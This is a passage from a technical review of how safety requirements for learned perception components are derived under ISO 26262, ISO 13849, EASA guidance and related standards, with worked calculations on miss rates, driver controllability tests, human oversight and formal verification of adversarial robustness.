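*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) has a similar problem with the numbers in its worked example, which derives requirements for a module that decides whether a car is on a road where the driver may let go of the wheel. Under ISO 26262, the feature receives no integrity level because the driver remains responsible. The paper still identifies a hazard under ISO 21448, because the module could mistake an ordinary road for the motorway beside it.

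The resulting list requires any loss of accuracy to stay below 1% when the satellite position is up to 5 metres out. It also requires at least 99% of classifications to be correct, with no more than one false classification in ten hours. If the module classifies the road five times a second, it makes 180,000 classifications in ten hours. The 99% requirement would allow 1,800 of these to be wrong, while the ten-hour requirement would allow only one. The paper offers the list as a proof of concept and does not derive any of its figures from an acceptable accident rate.

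### From a missed sign to a missed image

Aviation is further from setting such a target, because its regulators normally set a maximum failure probability for hardware but a level of development rigour for software. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed relating the probability targets to a model's performance metrics. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, expects such a link to become mandatory, but finds that the guidance does not explain how to derive a valid performance requirement from a safety target. In 2025 a joint industry committee, EUROCAE WG-114 and SAE G-34, was still writing the standard that should provide the detail.

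Pai, who works at NASA's Ames Research Center, gives an example of how the target could be derived. A camera on a taxiing aircraft feeds images to a network that detects "no entry" signs, and the system alerts the crew when the aircraft approaches one. Pilots are also looking for the signs, so the safety assessment classes a failed alert as minor and allows 10⁻³ per flight hour. Within that allowance, it budgets 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight for missed signs, with an average flight lasting four hours. An aircraft encounters two signs on an average flight, so Pai halves the budget to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation.

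The system judges each sign from 12 images. Pai takes this number from an earlier study by Dmitriev and colleagues, but the figures behind it show roughly where it comes from. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, or 15.43 metres per second. The pilot needs 3 seconds to react, the aircraft brakes at 6 metres per second squared, and the network must detect signs from 85 metres away. This gives:

- distance covered while the pilot reacts: 15.43 × 3 = 46.3 metres
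- braking distance: 15.43² / (2 × 6) = 19.8 metres
- distance left for detection: 85 − 46.3 − 19.8 = 18.9 metres
- time left for detection: 18.9 / 15.43 = 1.22 seconds

At about ten images a second, the network has time for 12 images. The aircraft covers more than half of the distance while the pilot reacts. If the aircraft braked by itself, the network would have time for about 30 more images.

The system confirms a sign if at least 6 of the 12 images contain a detection, in any order. It therefore misses the sign if the network fails on 7 or more images. If p is the probability of a miss in one image, the binomial formula gives

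P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. For p = 0.1, exactly seven misses have a probability of 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ and eight have 0.3 × 10⁻⁵. Larger numbers add almost nothing, so the total is 5 × 10⁻⁵. The total reaches the permitted 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124, which is the highest tolerable miss rate. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, which brings the risk of missing a sign down to a quarter of the allowance.

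The miss rate the network is allowed depends heavily on the confirmation rule. By the same formula, the network could miss about 17% of images if five detections were enough, but only about 8% if the system needed seven. A lower threshold also makes false alarms more likely. Pai leaves false alarms for later work and says that the present requirements are therefore too optimistic.

The remaining question is how many test images it takes to show that the network meets its target. Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the chance that a rate measured on a sample differs from the true rate by more than a tolerance ε. To keep that chance below δ, the number of independent samples must be at least

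n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Pai chooses δ = 0.001 and sets ε to 0.012, half the distance between the required 0.1 and the tolerable 0.124. This gives 7.601 / 0.000288, or 26,393 images after rounding up. If the network misses 10% of them, engineers can be fairly sure that its true miss rate is below 11.2%, which is within the 12.4% limit. Hoeffding's inequality is pessimistic because it holds for any distribution. Pai notes that a normal approximation would need fewer samples, and with the same figures it gives roughly 6,800.

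A target of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation thus becomes a miss rate of one image in ten, which a laboratory can measure in a reasonable time. The same formula would turn a target of one in a billion into a miss rate of about 2% per image. That looks too easy, and it depends on treating the 12 images as independent, although Pai admits that successive frames are not.

### Rain, glare and human eyesight

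Pai's miss rate is an average over the images an aircraft encounters, and an average can hide a dangerous condition. Suppose there is fog during 2% of taxi operations, and the network misses 90% of images in fog and 8% in clear air. Its overall miss rate is 0.98 × 0.08 + 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.096, which meets the requirement. But the system would miss nearly every sign in fog, so it would miss about 2% of all signs, a hundred times the permitted rate.

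Engineers call a model robust if it keeps working when conditions vary, though Shahbeigi and Hawkins find no agreed formal definition. Pai attributes failures under unusual conditions to a poorly defined operational design domain. He suggests splitting the tolerable miss rate into a share for robustness failures and a share for all other failures. This would make developers look for unusual inputs, but each share would still be an average.

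Setting a separate limit for each condition avoids the problem. In *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) divide the operational design domain into partial domains, such as a highway in sunshine and the same highway in rain. They attach performance requirements to each partial domain and add more until the set covers every condition that affects the network. Under this scheme, the aircraft's network would fail its test in fog. AMLAS, the York group's process for learned components, instead develops performance and robustness requirements separately.

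Hawkins requires the stop-sign network to keep its score of 0.90 over stated ranges of six features: rain, fog, the angle of glare, the general light level, how much of the sign is hidden (up to 50%) and how badly it is damaged. Hawkins also requires data on every viable combination of these features. In theory there are 1,728 combinations. The example's data set has about 52,000 images of 43 kinds of traffic sign, an average of fewer than one image for each kind of sign in each combination. Even if nine in ten combinations never occur, the average is only about seven.

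Developers therefore have to focus on the conditions most likely to cause problems. Hawkins has people outside the development team assemble the final test data. They include extra images of conditions at the extremes of each range and of difficult combinations, such as a half-hidden sign in fog and low light. Too few of the collected images show heavy rain, so synthetic images make up the shortfall. Mathematical models produce the fog, and generative AI produces the rain and glare. Random checks help keep the synthetic images realistic, but a network that copes with artificial rain may still fail in real rain.

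Someone still has to decide how much fog the network must tolerate. One option is to require the model to recognise whatever a human driver still can, an approach from work by Hu and colleagues that Shahbeigi and Hawkins describe. Researchers can find this limit by experiment, and it suits roads whose signs are designed for human eyes. However, no current system can meet the requirement if it means never missing anything a person would see, so a human standard also needs a permitted miss rate.

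Hawkins applies this standard to fog, requiring the network to spot stop signs at least as well as a competent human driver. Tests with a method called DeepCert show that the chosen network keeps its score of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. The haze level describes how strongly the testers altered the images, so to compare the network with a driver, they would also have to measure how well people spot signs at the same level. A competent driver who can barely see will also slow down, so spotting signs equally well makes the car equally safe only if the car slows down too.

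Testing can also show that the requirement itself is wrong. In *From Failure to Alignment*, Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) tested an automatic braking system in a driving simulator, varying the weather and the pedestrians' size, clothing and direction. The car failed to brake properly in some scenes with small children, with people crossing from left to right and with bad weather. Developers can respond to such failures by changing the system, making the requirement more precise or stating the limits of the operational design domain more clearly. Bennaceur and colleagues treat extreme fog as a sign that the domain was too loosely defined.

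This last response is open to abuse, since a developer could improve any miss rate by excluding the conditions in which the network does badly. Excluding fog is reasonable if the car can detect it and stop driving itself, but excluding small children is not, because they will be on the road anyway.

### Tracing a number back to the hazard

The case study by Shahbeigi and colleagues follows the reasoning from the hazard to the model's targets for a car that keeps itself in the centre of its lane. The car travels at 31 metres per second on a US highway, and a network finds the lane markings. The main requirements are:

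- System: the car stays within the safe drivable area, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour.
- Perception: the estimated position in the lane is not wrong by more than 0.66 metres for more than 143 frames in a row, with a failure probability of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour.
- Model: accuracy is at least 0.889, recall (the share of real markings that the network finds) is above 0.910, and precision (the share of reported markings that are real) is above 0.995.

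Shahbeigi and colleagues also propose a template for requirements on learned components, with fields for the context, the metric, its limit, the number of inputs over which the limit applies, the permitted probability of failure and the confidence in the figure. Hawkins's false-detection requirement would have been much harder to misread in this form, and testers would have known whether to calculate the 95% for each sign or across all signs.

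The step from perception to the model is the least convincing. Successive images resemble each other, so an error in one frame is likely to continue in the next. Shahbeigi and colleagues represent this with a failure rate that grows by a factor of 1.05. They report that the network may then be wrong in at most 2.7% of frames, an accuracy of 0.973. They nevertheless set the required accuracy at 0.889, citing other safeguards in the design and the results of offline validation. This allows errors in 11.1% of frames, about four times as many, and they give no figures for how much the safeguards contribute.

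The stricter figure is hard to reproduce. If a failure rate grew by 5% with every frame, it would increase about a thousandfold over 143 frames. To stay below the study's limit of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, it would have to start below 10⁻¹², which is far smaller than 0.027. Shahbeigi and colleagues may have used a different calculation, since they leave the full derivation to a later paper.

The requirement on position also changes meaning between the perception level and the model level. The perception requirement limits how long an error above 0.66 metres may last. The model requirement limits the mean squared error to "0.66 m", but a squared error is measured in square metres. A mean of 0.66 square metres corresponds to a typical error of 0.81 metres, which is above the perception requirement's threshold. Limiting the average also doesn't limit how long a large error lasts.

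These gaps are visible only because the study gives a written reason for each link. The study therefore makes a good case for traceability, but its figures are not suitable to copy.

A correctly derived rate can still be based on the wrong errors. Shahbeigi and Hawkins cite research showing that high recall does not by itself mean safe operation. Missing someone walking along the pavement may do no harm, while missing someone in the car's path could be fatal. Shahbeigi and colleagues therefore want the severity of each kind of error to guide the thresholds. For a pedestrian detector, this could mean a separate, stricter limit on missing people the car could reach before it stops. Without one, the overall result could look good because the detector finds most of the many people on the pavement, even if it misses some of the few in the road.

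## The view that people can avoid or control the hazard

On this view, safety requirements should account for people's ability to avoid or control a hazard. If a detector misses someone in the road, that person may still jump back, or a driver may brake in time. When people can reliably prevent harm in these ways, the risk is smaller, so the technology can meet a lower requirement.

In the warehouse robot example, half the people still in danger jumped clear. If the robot moved slowly enough for 95 in 100 to step aside, the share who could not escape would fall from a half to a twentieth. According to the accident formula, the network could then miss ten times as many people without causing more injuries.

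People also tend to make different mistakes from a neural network, so a human driver may well see a crouching worker whom the network misses. Ignoring human reactions would also be expensive, because many steering faults in a car could contribute to a fatal crash, and engineers would have to treat a slight pull to one side as strictly as a sudden full turn of the wheel.

### Escape and control

Avoidability depends on how fast the danger develops and whether the exposed person notices it and has room to move. Controllability depends on whether a driver or remote operator has working controls and enough time to understand what has gone wrong.

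Avoidability and controllability can differ widely for the same event. If a car drifts towards a cyclist from behind, the cyclist cannot see it coming, but an attentive driver can easily steer back. If a driverless forklift reverses at walking pace with its alarm sounding, nobody can take control of it, but most people can step aside.

### Avoidability in machinery and industry

ISO 13849-1, the standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, grades a hazard by three parameters. Panel Builder US's *EN ISO 13849-1* summarises them as the severity of the injury (S), the frequency or duration of exposure (F) and the possibility of avoiding the hazard or limiting the harm (P). Each parameter has two values. P1 means that avoidance is possible under specific conditions, and P2 means that it is scarcely possible. Together the three values determine the required performance level, from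 a to e.

A heavy version of the warehouse robot could injure someone permanently (S2) in aisles where people work all day (F2). Its protective stop must reach level e if workers can hardly get out of the robot's way, but only level d if they can do so under specific conditions. Level d allows the stop to fail dangerously about ten times as often as level e.

The choice between P1 and P2 therefore matters a good deal, and the 2023 edition gives more help with it. According to IBF Solutions, which sells risk assessment software, assessors now rate each of five factors as A, B or C, and the combination of ratings gives P1 or P2. One factor is how quickly the hazardous situation arises. IBF Solutions also reports that manufacturers can still use the previous edition to show that they meet EU machinery law until 15 May 2027.

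The risk graph in Part 5 of IEC 61508 includes a similar parameter. According to VDE Verlag, IEC 61511-3, a related standard for the process industry, uses P1 when people can avoid the consequences under certain conditions and P2 when they almost never can. IEC (2010) describes the Part 5 methods as simplified illustrations of general principles, so a company that uses the graph has to decide for itself which conditions are sufficient for P1.

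*An Improved Risk Graph Approach for Determination of Safety Integrity Levels* argues that, with only two levels, assessors may have to choose between a value that is too cautious and one that is too optimistic, and that they are more likely to disagree because there is no middle ground. This further problem also applies to machinery. If most workers can dodge the robot but those carrying boxes cannot, neither P1 nor P2 describes the aisle well.

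### From ASIL D to ASIL B

ISO 26262 has four classes for road vehicles, and they cover escape as well as control, because they count other people in traffic along with the driver:

- C0: controllable in general. This class has no percentage.
- C1: simply controllable. At least 99% of drivers or other traffic participants can usually avoid the harm.
- C2: normally controllable. At least 90% can.
- C3: difficult to control or uncontrollable. Fewer than 90% can.

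Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* quotes the 90% figure from the standard's Annex B. Some engineers use 85% instead, as fka's *Safety requirements for Steer-by-Wire-Steering Systems* (2022) does. The lower figure comes from the usual way of testing drivers.

To find the ASIL, engineers combine the controllability class with severity, from S1 to S3, and exposure, from E1 to E4. The official table works like a sum. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) notes that only the highest possible total, 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, leads to ASIL D. A total of 9 gives ASIL C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality management (QM). The part of the table reproduced in *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) fits this pattern. For the most common driving situations, E4, the grades are:

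| Severity | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1, light or moderate injuries | QM | A | B |
| S2, severe injuries, survival probable | A | B | C |
| S3, life-threatening or fatal injuries | B | C | D |

Suppose a lane-keeping assistant suddenly steers a car towards oncoming traffic. The crash could kill (S3), and cars meet oncoming traffic on most journeys (E4). If the assistant can turn the wheel so hard that many drivers could not hold it, the hazard is in controllability class C3 and the requirement is ASIL D. If the steering motor is weak enough that at least 99% of drivers could keep the car in its lane, the class is C1 and the requirement drops to ASIL B, even though severity and exposure are unchanged. The target rate for dangerous hardware failures then relaxes from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ per hour, and for ASIL B it is only a recommendation.

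The motor itself has to be weak. ISO 26262 requires engineers to leave the system's own safety mechanisms out of the hazard analysis, so the hazard from a strong motor is still rated C3 even if software limits the motor's force. The software limiter then has to help meet the ASIL D requirement. Claims about what a driver can control may therefore depend on conventional protection.

Once severity and exposure are fixed, controllability determines the grade. *Agonising Over ASILS* (2018), a paper published by the wheel-motor company Protean Electric, calls controllability the critical factor. The paper finds the standard's examples of driver behaviour reasonably helpful, but says it is less clear how engineers should build evidence for the controllability class they choose.

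### What twenty drivers can show

RESPONSE 3's *Code of Practice for the Design and Evaluation of ADAS* (2009), from a European car industry project on advanced driver assistance systems (ADAS), fills part of this gap. It offers three ways to reach a final judgement on controllability. A panel of experts from several disciplines can decide, ordinary drivers who don't know what is coming can take part in a test, or the development team can recommend approval directly.

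For the driver test, the code accepts twenty valid results as evidence for class C2, provided that all twenty drivers cope. The reasoning is statistical. If a share p of all drivers can control the event, the chance that n randomly chosen drivers all succeed is pⁿ. Once that chance is no more than 5%, testers can claim with 95% confidence that the true share is higher than p. The number of drivers they need is therefore

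n = ln(0.05) / ln(p), rounded up

| Share of drivers to be shown | Drivers needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 85% | 19 |
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |

If all 20 drivers in a test succeed, the result shows with 95% confidence only that at least about 86% of drivers can cope, since 0.86²⁰ is just under 0.05. This supports the code's 85%, but not the 90% in ISO 26262. A function can therefore pass the accepted test for C2 even though the evidence is consistent with 14% of drivers failing, when the class allows no more than 10%. Supporting the 90% figure would require 29 drivers, all of them successful.

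In *How Many Participants Are Required for Validation of Automated Vehicle Interfaces* (2021), BMW researchers calculated that one driver failing raises the number needed to show 85% from 19 to 30, and a second failure raises it to 40. They suggest testing 59 drivers, which still supports 85% if up to four fail. They also advise against adding drivers after a disappointing result, since the calculation assumes that testers fixed the number in advance.

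Such a test cannot practically establish class C1. Even with 299 drivers, a function that exactly 99% of drivers can control would pass only one time in twenty. A function would need to be controllable by about 99.93% of drivers to have an 80% chance of passing. According to the code, testing for C1 takes too much effort, so companies commonly rely on expert judgement to separate C1 from C2. The step to ASIL B in the steering example would then depend on that judgement.

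The engineering company fka designed and ran studies to check such opinions on a German test track in spring 2022. The cars had steer-by-wire, which replaces the mechanical link between the steering wheel and the road wheels with electronics. Experts set up six kinds of steering failure at a strength they judged to be C0, the mildest class. One failure made the road wheels swing from side to side for 2.1 seconds while the car drove straight at 80 kilometres per hour.

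Six cars each had two of the failures. For each car, fka invited 28 drivers to be sure of 20 valid results. No driver experienced more than two failures, because people who expect a failure react differently. The rule was to accept the experts' rating only if every driver stayed in the lane.

This design can expose a badly wrong rating, but it cannot confirm C0. If only 95% of drivers could hold the lane, all twenty drivers in a test would still do so 36% of the time. A hazard with that rate belongs in C2, but the test would often leave it in C0, where ISO 26262 requires no integrity level.

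### Japan's levels for learned components

The standards for machines and cars grade a hazard or a safety function, and engineers then have to work out what the grade means for a neural network. Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) instead assigns a level directly to the learned component. Its voluntary *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline* (2023) defines seven AI safety levels: 0, 0.1, 0.2, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The top four correspond roughly to SIL 1 to 4. According to Oiwa's *Quality Management for Machine Learning Systems*, the level determines how intensive the quality process must be.

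For harm to people, developers look up the severity of the injury and what a human can do about it:

| Expected harm | Unavoidable | Avoidable through human oversight | Human check or manual operation always needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One or more deaths | use IEC 61508 | use IEC 61508 | use IEC 61508 |
| Permanent disability | use IEC 61508 | 2 | 1 |
| Serious injury | use IEC 61508 | 1 | 0.2 |
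| Minor injury | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Minor injury that victims can easily avoid | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Where the table refers to IEC 61508, developers first do the usual analysis under that standard or a similar one for their field. They then convert the SIL assigned to the learned component into the AI safety level with the same number. If the result is 3 or 4, AIST expects them to redesign the system to rely less on the component. A second table covers economic losses in the same way.

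AIST is more cautious than ISO 26262 about fatal hazards. Under ISO 26262, a driver's ability to react can lower the grade for a possible death by two steps. AIST's table gives no automatic reduction for human oversight when someone could die, although the IEC 61508 analysis may still take avoidance into account. AIST also avoids counting the same human reaction twice. If victims can easily avoid a minor injury and nobody oversees the system, the level falls from 1 to 0.2, but no lower than oversight alone would bring it.

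The table doesn't specify how often a supervisor must succeed in preventing harm. Suppose the warehouse robot could cause a serious but not permanent injury. Without a supervisor, developers have to carry out the full IEC 61508 analysis. If they appoint someone who could prevent the injury, the network needs only level 1. If the table included a percentage like those in ISO 26262, developers would find it harder to claim this reduction for a supervisor who watches forty robots at once.

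### Handing over control

ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), known as TS 8200, sets out a framework for letting a supervisor see what a machine is doing and intervene to correct it. It defines controllability as the property of an AI system that lets a controller, who may be an authorised human or another external agent, intervene in how the system works. To be controllable, the system must present its state to the controller and must accept and carry out the controller's instructions.

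Designers begin by listing the system's states and marking which are safe. A state can be safe even though the system is failing at its job, as when a robot stops for a stray cardboard box. ISO/IEC treats uncertain states as unsafe. It also accepts that a deep learning system may always have unidentified states, because developers cannot determine all its possible outputs in advance.

If the depth network misses a worker, the supervisor's screen may show a clear aisle and normal operation, because it displays the robot's data. The supervisor can catch the error only by seeing the worker independently of the network, for instance through a window or on the raw camera image.

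In a transfer of control, one controller releases the controls and another takes them over. ISO/IEC advises designers to estimate the time, energy and other resources this takes, as well as its side effects on the surroundings. The robot's software may be unable to detect reliably whether the operator is ready, and the operator may not know what the robot was about to do.

Suppose the robot is travelling at 1.5 metres per second when it requests help from a remote operator. The operator needs four seconds to look at the screen, understand the scene and take the controls, during which the robot travels 6 metres. If the obstacle is 4 metres away, the handover comes too late. If the software also releases the controls as soon as it sends the request, neither the software nor the operator is steering for those 6 metres. The robot should brake before it requests help, and its software should keep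 control until the operator confirms the transfer.

Controllability is a feature of the system in TS 8200, but in ISO 26262 it depends on how many people can avoid the harm. A machine with a clear display and a working stop button could meet both TS 8200 conditions and still belong in ISO 26262's class C3 if the danger develops faster than anyone can press the button.

Article 14 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. It must match the level of risk, the system's autonomy and the context of use. Providers must build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, or specify measures for the organisation using it to carry out.

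Article 14 also lists what the overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

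Like TS 8200, Article 14 concerns the means of intervention. It sets no minimum success rate, and it doesn't lower the integrity level that a safety standard requires. It also doesn't apply directly to cars and aircraft, which have their own EU safety laws. However, the Act requires the authorities to take its requirements into account when they write new rules under those laws.

### A supervisor can add risk

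In all of these schemes, a human can reduce the danger but never increase it. ISO/IEC TR 5469 warns that keeping a person in the loop sometimes fails to reduce the risk enough, and can introduce new risks. In its example, an automated car drives very carefully because of black ice on the road. The driver doesn't know about the ice, so they can't see why the car is so slow, and they take over.

The risk with a supervisor therefore has two parts:

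accidents per hour = system errors per hour × P(not corrected) + needless takeovers per hour × P(accident, given a needless takeover)

Suppose that the car makes one dangerous error every 10,000 hours, and that each error causes an accident unless the driver corrects it. The driver corrects nine out of ten. The driver also takes over needlessly once every 100 hours, and one in a thousand of these takeovers ends in an accident. With these invented figures, uncorrected errors and needless takeovers each cause 10⁻⁵ accidents per hour, for a total of 2 × 10⁻⁵. Without the driver the rate would be 10⁻⁴, so the driver cuts the accident rate to a fifth.

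Now suppose engineers improve the system until it makes one dangerous error in a million hours, while the driver behaves as before. The accident rate would be 10⁻⁶ per hour without the driver, but it is about ten times higher, 10⁻⁵, with the driver. The better the system becomes, the more the outcome depends on how often people intervene when they shouldn't. A controllability class does not capture this, because it describes only how well people cope once a hazard exists.

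Better information can help the supervisor decide whether to intervene. ISO/IEC TR 5469 describes an aid that simulates the likely results of different decisions and shows them to the supervisor. In the black-ice case, even a simple warning about the road surface might have stopped the driver from taking over. Designers could also make needless intervention harder, but then the driver would find it harder to intervene when the car makes a mistake.

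### When nobody is driving

Level 3 systems still depend on a driver, but only part of the time. *Code of Practice for the Development of Automated Driving Functions* (Cao, Griffon and colleagues, 2022) updated the RESPONSE 3 approach for such cars. The driver must be ready to take over at any time, given enough warning, and developers must make sure that drivers can manage the transition. Experiments and accident records are needed to establish whether drivers do so in practice. Cao and colleagues recommend that developers also define a fallback that works without the driver, such as stopping the car in its lane, in case the driver fails to respond.

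According to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, the controllability class is generally expected to rise to C3 from Level 3 upwards, because the person in the car may be unable to take any control, for example because they are blind or never learned to drive. The lane-keeping hazard then goes back to ASIL D. Engineers can still carry out the rest of the analysis, as in *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2017), which covers an unsupervised vehicle that protects roadworks on motorway hard shoulders.

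The rise to C3 need not apply to every hazard, because ISO 26262 also considers whether other traffic participants can avoid harm, and they can still react when the car has no driver. If a driverless shuttle moves forward at walking pace when it should stand still, nearly everyone in front of it may be able to step aside. A lower class than C3 seems defensible in that case, provided that developers test whether the people who will be on the street can do so, including children and people who walk slowly.

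*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) proposes two measures to help fill the gap left by having no driver. "Transferability" is the vehicle's ability to hand over to a fallback system and reach a safe condition before a fault leads to a hazardous event. Its classes range from T0 (a seamless switch to a full backup) to T3 (no workable fallback). "Predictability" is how well other road users can anticipate what the vehicle will do before they have to commit to an action. The paper offers both measures as extra evidence and does not use them to relax the ASIL.

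Transferability depends on the scene as well as the design. A driverless truck that can reliably pull onto the hard shoulder after a fault would be in class T1. Where roadworks block the shoulder, the truck can only stop in its lane, which may put it in T2. Shinde and colleagues would then have the developers qualify the claim, test further or keep the truck off such roads. They base each class on the lower confidence limit of the success rate, so a short run of successes is weak evidence for a T1 claim.

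Such evidence is much easier to collect for a machine than for drivers. Engineers can repeatedly inject faults into a test rig, so 299 successful trials are a realistic target, although the trials must represent road conditions. If the fallback relies on learned perception, engineers still have to specify how well that perception must perform.

Predictability is closer to avoidability. A pedestrian who can tell from a van's movement that it will not stop can stay on the kerb. Shinde and colleagues propose measuring predictability in studies with human observers, and they distinguish pedestrians, cyclists, car drivers and professional truck drivers, who may each read the same movement differently. Because these studies also depend on human participants, they would need the same sample sizes that make C1 impractical to prove for drivers.

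## The view that resistance to attack must be part of the requirement

Measured miss rates and controllability classes are based on the assumption that nobody is trying to cause the failure. An attacker who finds one input that fools a detector can use it repeatedly, so security specialists want the requirement to state which attacks the learned component must withstand.

Suppose a stop-sign detector misses one sign in 10,000. At a junction passed by 2,000 cars a day that use it, about one car misses the sign every five days. If someone alters the sign so that nine cars in ten miss it, 1,800 cars a day drive through without stopping. Yet in a country with a million such junctions, the average miss rate rises only from 0.01% to about 0.0101%, so the attack would hardly show in the fleet's statistics.

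Confirming a sign from several images, as Pai's system does, may not help either, because an alteration to the sign appears in every image.

Engineers can write resistance to attack into a requirement in two ways. They can set a limit on how much an input may change and require a correct output for every change within that limit, or they can start from who might attack and what those attackers could do.

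### Correct output for every small change

To a network, an image is a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel. Write x for that list, f for the network and y for the correct answer. The bounded form of the requirement is

f(x′) = y for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

where ‖x′ − x‖ is the distance between the altered image and the original. Researchers often use the largest change to any single value as the distance. If ε is 2/255, an attacker may shift every colour value at once, but none by more than two of the 255 brightness steps. Another common choice is the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. This allows a large change to a few values or a tiny change to many.

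This form is attractive because it covers every attack within the limit, including those nobody has invented yet. Defences without such a guarantee have a poor record. The Bureau of Indian Standards text of ISO/IEC TR 5469 lists several, such as adversarial training, which adds altered images to the training data, and two filters, MagNet and Defense-GAN, which try to clean an image before it reaches the network. Researchers later found cases in which both filters failed. Random changes to the input and groups of different models have also proved insufficient in some tests.

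Testing alone cannot establish the bounded property. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If each value can change by up to two steps in either direction, the number of possible images has more than 105,000 digits. Engineers need a method that covers all of these images at once.

### Formal verification

A verification tool calculates with ranges of values. Suppose an input between 0.4 and 0.6 goes to two neurons, both of which pass it on unchanged, and the output is the first neuron's value minus the second's. The true output is always zero. A tool that tracks only the range of each neuron doesn't record that the two values are equal, so it computes an output range of −0.2 to 0.2.

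If the requirement is an output below 0.15, the tool cannot yet prove or disprove that the network meets it. It can split the input range at 0.5 and treat each half separately. In each half, the neurons' ranges are only 0.1 wide, so the output lies between −0.1 and 0.1, which proves that the requirement is met. Better tools also track linear relations between neurons, which reduces the need for splitting. In a large network, however, the number of cases can double with every split, and the tool may run out of time. A run therefore ends in a proof, a counterexample or no result.

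Developers of these tools have compared them in a yearly competition since 2020. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, both call verification an open problem. A tool named α,β-CROWN, from a team led at the University of Illinois, won in both years. Its 2026 results vary greatly with the network:

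| Network | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision-avoidance advice for aircraft, 5 inputs | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small object detector, images of 52 × 52 pixels | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Image classifiers trained to be provable, hard cases | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Some of the aircraft network's 186 problems originally took days to solve, but three tools now solve all of them within a limit of about two minutes per problem. That network has only five inputs, however, far fewer than a camera image. Size alone does not make a network impossible to verify, since α,β-CROWN also proved all 18 properties set for an image network with 138 million parameters, though some of those properties allowed changes to only a single pixel.

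The traffic-sign result is the most relevant to a car and the most discouraging. Its three classifiers use weights reduced mostly to +1 and −1 so they can run on cheap hardware, and two of them recognise more than 95% of German signs in ordinary tests. The problems cover only three images per network, each with five limits from 1 to 15 brightness steps. Nine images are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they show that an engineer can infer little about the bounded property from high accuracy.

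The object detector did much better, partly because its developers had trained it on altered images. It also had an easier requirement, which was to still find the object with at least one of its boxes. A detector could meet that requirement while reporting any number of objects that aren't there, which Hawkins's limit on false stop signs would not allow.

Developers can train a network so that tools can prove more about it. Ladner and colleagues report that one such network correctly classifies 83.5% of test images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. α,β-CROWN could prove that the network classifies 66.0% of the test images correctly under every change of up to two steps. For a network with a limit of eight steps, the proven share was about 35%, and ordinary accuracy was below 58%.

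The tools make mistakes too. NeuralSAT, which came fourth in 2026, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one. Anyone who relies on a proof in a safety case must therefore justify trusting the program that produced it. The competition's organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check. They also note that many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, whereas real hardware rounds its results. Because of this rounding, a proof may not hold in borderline cases when the network runs in a car.

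### Randomised smoothing

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) offers a guarantee that does not require any analysis of the network's interior. The system makes many copies of an image, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to each, has the network classify them all and returns the most common answer. If the network gives that answer with probability p, and p is above a half, then no change smaller than

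R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

in Euclidean distance can alter the result. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a bell curve lies. For p = 0.99 it is 2.33.

The reason is that the noisy copies of an image and those of a slightly altered image overlap heavily, so the network's answers on the two sets cannot differ much. In the worst case, an alteration of size ‖δ‖ lowers the probability of the original answer to

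Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the radius R is 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58, on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1. An alteration of 0.29 can lower the probability to 88% at worst, and one of 0.58 can lower it to 50%, at which point another answer could become the most probable. If engineers know only p about the network, they cannot certify a larger radius.

A guarantee with a radius of 0.58 covers only small changes to an image. If an attacker changes all 150,528 values in a 224 × 224 colour image equally, the guarantee covers a change to each value of 0.58 divided by the square root of 150,528. That is 0.0015, or about 0.4 of one brightness step. If the attacker changes only a patch of 10 by 10 pixels, it covers about 9 steps per value. A white sticker on a red sign changes the green and blue values by far more than that, so the guarantee does not cover it.

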